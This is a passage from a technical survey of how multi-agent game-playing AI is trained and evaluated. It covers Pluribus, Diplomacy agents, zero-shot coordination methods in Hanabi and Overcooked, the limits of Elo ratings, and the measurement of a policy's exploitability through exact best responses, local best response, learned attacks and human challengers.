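Pluribus computed a blueprint with a sampled form of CFR in self-play, then searched for a better strategy during play. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. During matches, Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

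The developers tested Pluribus in two ways, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the result. In the first test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two leading professionals, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. In the second, one copy played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time, from a group of 13 professionals who had each won over $1 million at poker. The second test lasted 12 days, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

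Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against five humans, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. With a big blind of $100, this is $480 per 100 hands. Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about that much. In the matches with five copies of Pluribus, the program's margin was 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover.

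The match against five humans is the better test of how Pluribus would do at an ordinary table. TechSpot reported that the copies of Pluribus in the other test could not communicate, which prevented deliberate collusion. But they all used the same strategy, so that test doesn't show how Pluribus would do against several unfamiliar players. Neither test measured how much two cooperating opponents could win from Pluribus.

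Six-player hold'em may also be an unusually favourable case. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the first round of betting, so many hands quickly become two-player contests. This may partly explain why CFR worked so well without a theorem to guarantee it. Brown and Sandholm themselves note that it is easy to construct small multiplayer games in which common self-play methods never reach a meaningful solution.

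### Diplomacy and staying close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres. They move at the same time and often need each other's support to advance. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

DORA, an early agent for no-press Diplomacy, learned by self-play without any human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player form of the game but played poorly with agents other than itself in the seven-player game. This failure is an example of the equilibrium selection problem in a full-size game.

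Diplodocus, the agent that Meta's researchers introduced in that paper, stayed close to the way people play. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human games, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from that imitation policy. This is the penalty from magnetic mirror descent, with the imitation policy as the reference.

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the two are equally good, the trained policy keeps the same proportions. If the rarer move is worth 0.1 more, its probability rises to 23% with a penalty strength α of 0.1, and to 94% with an α of 0.02. The penalty therefore preserves people's arbitrary choices, while training can still correct a clear mistake.

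Earlier work had applied this penalty to hedge, a no-regret algorithm. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, where two versions of it ranked first and third under an Elo model. Cicero, Meta's later agent for the version of the game with negotiation, used the same kind of penalty.

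No theorem shows that staying close to human play leads to an equilibrium of the seven-player game or protects an agent from a coalition. The tournament showed that the approach works with a mixed field of human players, who presumably share many habits with the players in the training games. That result is little evidence of how the agent would do among mostly other programs. The method also needs a large collection of human games, which most new applications won't have.

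### Big 2

Most researchers have far less data and computation than Meta. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, used a laptop to train agents for a four-player card game in which players try to be the first to get rid of their 13 cards. Each agent took 7 to 13 hours to train. PPO training used 320,000 games, with the current policy playing all four seats.

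Patwa then had each agent play against three copies of a simple program. One program played at random, another always played its weakest legal cards, and a stronger one followed hand-written rules. An agent that was only as good as its opponents would win 25% of its games. The table shows the share of games each agent won.

| Training | Random opponents | Weakest-card opponents | Rule-based opponents |
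|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no entropy bonus | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO, entropy bonus 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, entropy bonus 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| PPO, bonus 0.05, some opponents from past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, bonus 0.05, only rule-based opponents | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Best method that learned action values instead | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |

As in two-player games, PPO did better with a moderate reward for randomness. Surprisingly, the agent that trained only against the rule-based program won fewer games against that program than the agent that never played against it in training (fifth row). Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent exposes the learner to only a small part of the game. This result also matters when testing a policy by training an opponent against it, because an opponent trained on a limited budget may be well short of a best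 response.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so the sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points. Patwa did not test any agent against people, train a best response to the finished policy, or mix agents from separate training runs. The experiment shows that self-play with little compute can produce a policy that beats simple programs at a four-player game, but not that the policy is hard to beat.

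### Three-player Liar's Poker

Dewey and colleagues trained opponents against their agent, Solly, which plays a small form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all the hands, such as "four 2s". The next player has to challenge the bid or make a higher one. If all the others challenge, the bidder may accept the challenge or raise the bid once more. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct, and otherwise pays each of them 1 unit. Unlike in hold'em, nobody folds, so all players stay involved until the end.

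Solly learned with R-NaD, the method used to train DeepNash. R-NaD isn't guaranteed to converge in games with three players. In 100 hands against two elite humans, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. Dewey and colleagues call this elite human-level play, but they acknowledge that the result doesn't differ significantly from zero. If 0.17 is the true margin, a match would need about 300 hands to distinguish it from zero.

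Dewey and colleagues also tested Solly by training agents against it. In each run, one agent learned to play against two fixed copies of Solly, and the researchers repeated this for every seat. The agent won about 1 unit a round, out of a maximum of 2, against a version of Solly with little training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play had therefore made Solly much harder for a single opponent to exploit. The researchers treat 0.25 as a lower bound on what an opponent could win, although an agent with a larger network did not win more.

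This test had only one learner, so it doesn't show what happens when two opponents train together. A small experiment with language models suggests why that matters. Solly won 55% of 1,000 two-player hands against OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Against two copies of o3, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12.

Solly's loss is small and may be due to chance. But Dewey and colleagues think the copies were in effect colluding, though unintentionally. Both copies bid according to the digits they held and interpreted other players' bids as if they did the same, so each copy's bids revealed its hand to the other. The researchers expect that people who can adapt would easily beat these models by reading the same signals. Solly couldn't do this because its policy was fixed.

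## Partners the agent has not trained with

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy does at least as well on average against an opponent who plays unexpectedly as against one who plays optimally. In a cooperative game, where all players get the same pay-off, a partner's unexpected move can lower everyone's pay-off. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a branch worth at least 3 and gets 7 if its opponent is careless. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch where both players get 8 if they play well, but only 1 if its partner is careless. An agent trained only with copies of itself has no experience of such partners.

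### Ten levers

Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each pull one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the remaining lever, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and chance early in training decides which. The agent then earns 1 every time it plays with its own copy. An agent from another training run has also settled on one of the nine, so the two have a one in nine chance of matching, and such pairs average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the lever that pays 0.9, which stands out because it is the only one with that payoff. But self-play never chooses it, because a pair that trains together can earn 1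 by agreeing on one of the other nine.

The choice of lever is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only among agents that share it. To measure how much a policy depends on conventions, researchers compare two scores. The self-play score is the average pay-off of a pair that trained together. The cross-play score of two separately trained pairs, A and B, is

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

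Here A₁ is pair A's policy for the first seat, B₂ is pair B's policy for the second, and J is their shared pay-off. Researchers usually run one program several times with different random seeds, which fix its random choices, and average the pay-off over all the pairings. In the lever game, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.11.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose agents play well together at their first meeting, even when different developers trained them. The developers may agree on the method but nothing else. This is easier than playing with human partners, who haven't agreed to any method.

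### Hanabi across training runs

Hanabi leaves far more room for private conventions, because players must work out what each hint is for. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, the leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Three misplayed cards end the game, normally with a score of 0.

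The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can widen with more players. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), ordinary PPO agents averaged 24.59 in four-player self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. Ataraxos's Hanabi scores also come from self-play.

### Overcooked with people

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can, for 20 points each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it on a plate. Some of the five kitchen layouts are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in one neither cook can finish a soup alone.

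"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested agents in a simplified version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout and split them into two halves. They trained one network to imitate the players in the first half and used it as a practice partner for a PPO agent. A second network imitated the players in the other half and served as the test partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well together but much worse with the test partner, often no better than an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with the human model did considerably better with the test partner.

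The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than with the simulated partner, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the simulated partner couldn't do. In one layout, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and stood waiting while its partner filled the other. In another, it would only walk one way around a ring and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

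### Other-play

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the lever game, trains an agent to do well with a partner who has made the arbitrary choices differently. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, these are the 5! = 120 ways of swapping the five colours. Training then maximises

average over symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

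where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, the program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. One player's red may be the other's blue, so "red means discard" stops working. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so choosing any of them earns 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever always stays the same, so other-play chooses it.

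Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task, predicting whether each card is playable, raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points teams earned before losing their last life, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

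Other-play removes only conventions that break the listed symmetries. Two agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", and one of the trained agents used this convention. The developer also has to know the symmetries, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate ones. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, other-play could do no better than choosing at random. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses such cases by letting agents see what their partners are attending to.

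All developers must also have the same description of the game. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) consider this rare in complex real settings. They instead train agents on many versions of a problem and show each agent only a noisy description of the current version.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents conventions by changing what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. The paper's example is a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, leave it off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and get 0.5 points.

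Self-play learns to use the light because it is free. In half of the runs it means "dog", and in the other half "cat", so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. Off-belief learning gives each action the value

Σ P₀(h) × [return from h if the agent takes this action and everyone then plays π₁]

The sum runs over the true states h that fit what the agent has seen. P₀ is the belief the agent would have if all past moves had come from a fixed policy π₀, and π₁ is the policy being learned. If π₀ is random, the light gives Bob no information, so guessing is worth 0 on average and he declines. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from either setting of the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from showing Bob the animal, and every training run learns to show him the animal.

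The resulting policy can serve as π₀ for each further round. At the second level, the agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, but it still doesn't assume a secret code. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The "colour agent" is an other-play agent that the researchers nudged towards hinting colours, and the "human imitator" is a network that copies games played by people.

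| Method | Own partner | Other training runs | Colour agent | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents had mostly settled on hinting card numbers, so they played well with each other but badly with a partner who hinted colours. Even the best off-belief agent scored 7 points less with the agent that imitated humans than with agents trained by its own method.

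Off-belief learning needs players to take turns. In the lever game, where both act at once, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Developers can get around this by pretending that one player moves first, but they then have to agree on which one. Unlike people, the method also doesn't adapt to a partner's habits during a game.

### A larger entropy bonus

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary PPO can do better in cross-play than these specialised methods if the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, is large enough. They use a game with three options to explain why. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first option or both choose the second, and lose 2 if they choose one of each. If either chooses the third, they earn 1.

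With a small bonus, some training runs settle on the first option and others on the second. With a large bonus, every run ends at the same policy, which gives the first two options equal probability p. With a partner that follows this policy, either of those options earns 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p on average. The third option earns 1, so it gets the highest probability. After training, the developer has each agent always take its most probable action, and the agents earn 1 with any partner produced by the same method.

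In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. The best earlier result was 24.30. With four players and a slightly different network, cross-play reached 24.30, compared with 0.31 for agents with the small bonus.

A large enough bonus provably leads every run to the same policy, but the proof covers only policies stored in a table and trained with exact gradients. That policy may also be poor. Suppose Alice loses 8 points by showing Bob the animal. If Bob guesses wrong with probability e, showing it earns 2 − 20e points on average, which is less than the 1 point for ending the game once e exceeds 5%. The bonus makes Bob guess wrong more often than that during training, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed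 only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

### Varied practice partners

Another approach is to let the agent practise with many partners and learn to adjust. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, do this for Overcooked with a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train several self-play agents from different random seeds.
2. Save copies of each throughout its training, so that the collection includes both beginners and experts.
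3. Train a new agent to do well with all of these fixed partners.

When paired with people, the resulting agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

The training partners have to include the kind of partner the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup when onion soup is also on the menu. The fictitious co-play agent had practised only with partners that maximised the game's reward. It ignored the person's choice and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

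Training with different random seeds may also produce similar partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore trains partners to score badly with each other, with a safeguard to keep them from learning to sabotage the game whenever they meet an unfamiliar partner. In a study with 25 people on one Overcooked layout, only the agent trained with this method scored above the average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

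In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adding training partners is often not enough. They block some of the game's states during training to create new versions of the game, which expose the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner, and they report good results with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and Liang (2026) vary both the partners and the environments in training, then test agents with new partners in new environments. This is closer to real use than testing with new partners in a familiar environment.

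### Staying close to human play

If the partners will be people, the agent can learn their conventions from recorded games. The Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play did this, and *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the idea to Hanabi. Its agent and a simpler one, trained as a best response to a human imitator, both scored higher with a mixed group of strangers than human experts did. However, the human experts did better than both agents when the partners were experts. The groups were small, and many experts normally play with people they know.

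The largest recent test of this kind is the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). Its organisers trained simulated human partners on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games. The partners learned much as Diplodocus did, by imitation and then by self-play with a KL penalty. The organisers keep them on a server so that developers can't train against them. Developers must register an experiment in advance to get 1,000 test games. The organisers tested off-belief learning, fictitious co-play, a best response to a human imitator, and an agent based on DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. They concluded that current methods still had significant difficulty with humanlike partners.

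All the recorded games came from one website whose players share a set of related conventions. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent can play with a beginner or a family that has its own habits.

### Tests for a policy that will work beside people

A cross-play average describes the policies a training method produces, but a developer releases only one of them. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), three of the eight seeds of one other-play program produced noticeably weaker policies than the rest. The developer therefore needs to test the exact policy it plans to release and look at its worst pairings as well as its average.

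The test partners should be trained with different methods. Wolski and colleagues compared 11 versions of other-play in Yokai that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these details made no meaningful difference. The researchers tested only one game and one method, and first discarded 11 other versions that did badly in self-play. Changing the partner's conventions can matter much more. The other-play agents dropped from 21.77 to 4.05 when paired with the colour agent.

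Testing with simulated people is an easy way to find problems, but the policy also has to be tested with real people who don't know how it was trained. Evaluators should report these people's first games separately from later ones, because people may learn to compensate for a bad partner. The sample should include people who don't cooperate, since a released policy will have to play with them too. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from their analysis, including games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Removing them may be reasonable when comparing training methods, but with those games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

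The test also has to record how the team fails. The other-play agent and its human partners lost all their lives in almost half of their games, even though their average score of 15.75 seems respectable. In Overcooked, colliding with an agent that doesn't give way wastes a few seconds. A warehouse robot that did the same could deliver plenty of boxes and still injure someone who didn't step aside, so its developers would need to count collisions and near misses as well as deliveries.

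## Measuring how far a policy can be exploited

A policy that copes with unfamiliar partners can still lose badly to an opponent who has studied it. Evaluators can calculate exactly how exploitable a policy is only in fairly small games. In larger games, they rely on ratings, or on programs or people that search for a strategy that beats the policy.

### Ratings and head-to-head play

The Elo system turns match results into one number for each player. It predicts that player A's average score against player B will be

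E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Here r_A and r_B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Search added 123 points to Ataraxos's rating, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the version without search.

Only differences between ratings matter, so an evaluator has to choose the zero point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) set it at perfect play, which was possible because a program can play Hex perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. Most games have no perfect player to use as a reference, so a rating compares a player with other rated players but doesn't show how far that player is from being unbeatable.

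Under the formula, odds also multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if this rule holds throughout the table. Results can break the rule even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Multiplying the first two odds gives A only a 57% chance of beating C. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict 67%, 64% and 78%, so each prediction is wrong by about 12 percentage points.

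The errors can be much worse when strategies form a cycle. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match in every pairing, although each result is certain. If a second scissors player joins, rock beats two of its three opponents and gets the top rating, about 180 points above paper. Elo then predicts that rock will score 74% against paper, although paper beats it every time. An evaluator can accidentally cause this by entering several similar versions of one agent in a tournament.

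Elo ratings alone don't reveal whether players beat each other in cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo still has a unique set of long-run ratings when its assumptions fail, but these ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as popular games with cycles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes a multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a few extra numbers to describe cycles. This can improve predictions among the players in the pool, but no rating system can account for opponents outside it.

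Head-to-head tables contain more information than ratings, because a ranking may not predict who wins a given pairing. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten language models from early 2026 played two-player no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. Grok 4 ranked third by average winnings, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked that high because it won by large margins in a few pairings, including one against GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of the matches. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash.

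### Exact exploitability

An exact calculation requires the rules of the game and the policy's probabilities at every information state. The program fixes one player's policy and works backwards from the end of the game to find the other player's best response.

Suppose both players in Kuhn's three-card poker choose at random. If the opener holds the middle card, passes and then faces a bet, the responder is equally likely to hold the low or the high card. Calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, so the best response is to call. If the opener would call, passing at the start averages 0. If the opener bets instead, the responder folds half the time and the opener wins 1. Otherwise the responder calls, and the opener is equally likely to win or lose 2. Betting therefore averages 0.5, so the best response at the start is to bet.

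The same steps give −0.5 for an opener with the low card and 1.5 for one with the high card, so an opener who plays the best response wins 0.5 per hand on average. A responder who plays the best response against a random opener wins 5/12, or about 0.417, per hand on average.

Researchers often report the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. This is called NashConv:

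NashConv(π) = Σ over players i of [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

Here uᵢ is player i's average pay-off and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the subtracted terms cancel, leaving the sum of the two players' average best-response pay-offs. For random play in Kuhn's game, this sum is 0.5 + 0.417 = 0.917. Exploitability is half of this, 0.458, which matches the value Reddi and colleagues report. Papers use both measures, so readers comparing results have to check for a factor of two.

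The program must choose one action for each information state rather than for each true state. A responder with the middle card who faces a bet from the random opener averages 0 by calling. If the program chose an action for each true state, the responder would call against the low card and fold against the high one, averaging 0.5, and the calculation would overstate exploitability.

The largest game that can be solved exactly for a best response depends on how well the program avoids repeating work. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues could compute a best response in 30 microseconds. The largest game in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues has 29 billion true states but only 27 million information states. Their program represents the game by each player's own sequences of actions, which takes far less memory than the full tree. It generates pay-offs as needed instead of storing them,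 and splits the work between processor threads after the first two moves. Exact calculation stops being feasible at roughly the size of limit hold'em.

Search lowers that limit considerably, because a program that searches doesn't store its policy. An evaluator has to run the search at every information state. Ataraxos takes 1.3 seconds per move, and at that speed 27 million information states would take one GPU more than a year.

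An exact result can also mislead if readers extend it to a bigger game. Rudolph and colleagues point out that success in Leduc poker depends on learning precise probabilities for a few situations that recur. In a large game, a policy has to play well in situations it has never seen. Even new research often lacks exact exploitability figures for large games. Reddi and colleagues calculate exploitability for only two of their ten games and compare agents in the others by their results against a fixed opponent.

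### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute for the exact calculation in no-limit hold'em. Their method, local best response, plays directly against the program under test and considers only one action ahead:

1. At the start of a hand, treat all the private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
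2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each holding by the probability that the program would take this action with it. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the value of each available action. Assume that the program may fold in reply to a bet, but that nobody bets again after that.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is worth more than 0.

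If there is no bet to call, the estimated value of betting an amount a is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a]

Here P is the money already in the pot, f is the probability that the program folds, and w is the probability of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 10. If the program folds half the time and the method wins 30% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5. Checking with a 40% chance of winning is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the method bets.

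Local best response's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more than the best response does. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs that had entered an annual computer poker competition. In 2016, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three in their matches against each other. These programs grouped similar hands, solved the smaller game, and used the solution in the full game. The table shows how much local best response won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, from three of them and from a fourth program that didn't group its cards.

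| Program | Fold or call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program without card grouping | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Against local best response, each of the competition programs lost more than four times as much as a player who always folds. Most of this loss came from the card grouping, since local best response could win it with bet sizes that the programs already covered. The competition had not revealed these losses, because the entrants shared the same basic design and didn't look for each other's weaknesses. Act1 was the least exploitable program in these tests but had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

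A win over Slumbot is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability. In 2026, Fan and Farina's agent beat a version of Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, less than a hundredth of what local best response won against the 2016 version. Newer programs can also lose more than a player who always folds. In the Game Arena tournament, GPT-5 mini lost an average of 949 thousandths of a big blind per hand to ordinary opponents.

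The results also depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the attack. Against Slumbot, local best response won almost five times as much when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. When it could bet earlier, it made large bets before it had much information about Slumbot's cards.

The program without card grouping shows that a failed attack can be misleading. Its strategy covered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and going all in. When local best response used the same four actions, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, although an exact best response limited to these actions would have won 90. When it used other bet sizes, it won 2,403. An evaluator who stopped after the first test would have missed that the program could lose three times as much as it would by always folding.

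### Learned attacks

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with learning, so that the same method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Once the policy under attack (the victim) is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and finding a best response is an ordinary single-player problem. Before each move, their attacker does the following:

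1. It samples the victim's hidden information, using the exact probabilities that follow from the victim's policy and its actions so far.
2. It simulates a continuation in which the victim follows its policy. The simulation stops at the end of the game or at a position that a value network evaluates.
3. It adds the result to an average for its own information state, so it can't choose moves based on hidden cards.
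4. After many simulations (800 in the small games), it chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

The attacker's network then learns to predict the moves that search prefers and the results of the games, which improves later searches.

In Leduc poker, the researchers could compare the attack's result with the exact answer. One victim was the agent trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. It is slightly more exploitable than random play, with a NashConv of 4.78 compared with 4.74.

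The learned attack won 4.46 from the trained agent and 4.07 from the random one, again summed over both seats. These are 93% and 86% of the true values, which is a good result for an attack. But they make the trained agent look much easier to exploit than the random one, when the two are almost equally exploitable. So a measured difference between two agents can come from how well the attacker learned to play against each one.

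No single attack works best against every victim. In a simplified form of hold'em, the learned attack found 99% of the random player's exploitability, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attack found only 69%. Local best response found 99% because it assumes that nobody bets again, which was exactly right in this case.

Attacks can also fail against a weak victim. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and attacked copies from different points in its training. The attacker beat an early copy but none of the copies that had trained at least twice as long. The researchers think the attacker never won by chance, so it had no wins to learn from. Yet even with search, the full agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

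When an attacker wins nothing, the evaluators have learned only that this attack failed with this much training. To interpret the failure, readers need to know how much computation the attacker used, how many times the evaluators trained it from scratch, and whether it had access to the victim's probabilities.

Evaluators can also test the attack on a policy with a known weakness. Lisý and Bowling used a player who always calls. The best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It bets on half of the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so with 200 big blinds at stake it averages 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet at any time and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds. An attack that found no weakness in this player would provide no evidence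 about a stronger one.

Learned attacks take a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, the attack took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation. In large games, it ran for a day on 68 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The method also needs the exact probability of every hidden state, so in its current form it can't be used for Stratego.

### Human challengers

People can find weaknesses without access to a policy's probabilities, and they sometimes try things no attack program would. A leading professional called OpenAI's 2017 bot for one-on-one Dota 2 unbeatable. Players at an event then played over 1,000 games against it, trying to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three types of successful exploit. In one, the player repeatedly lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens were following.

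OpenAI Five, the later agent for teams of five, had a weakness that depended on how the game started. In August 2018, it won its first two games against a strong human team but lost the third, in which the audience had deliberately picked bad characters for it (OpenAI, 2018).

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days, partly to find out how exploitable it was. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in this OpenAI Five Arena, and Five won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those abandoned games, Five's loss rate rises from 0.6% to 1%.

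One team beat the bot ten times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. A single win may be luck, but ten suggest that the team had found an approach it could repeat. For exploitability, that team's record matters more than the bot's 99.4% win rate. If other players can copy a successful approach, that win rate could also fall quickly.

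To check its training method, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computation used for Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Five's exploitability was at least 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The Arena result is still a reasonable guide to how Five would do against the public, but not against other programs.

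Arena players also had little time to look for weaknesses. They played for an average of two and a half hours, according to GamesBeat, though one person played for nearly 30. Paid experts with time to prepare, such as Niemeijer in his match against Ataraxos, can search more systematically. They can also explain how a weakness works, which helps developers fix it.

But experts are expensive, so these matches involve few people and few games. Over so few games of poker, luck can hide even a large difference in skill. Schmid and co-workers developed AIVAT, which removes some of the luck from the results without biasing the average. It makes a short match more informative about the strategies people tried, but it can't reveal a strategy that nobody thought of.

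### What recent claims rest on

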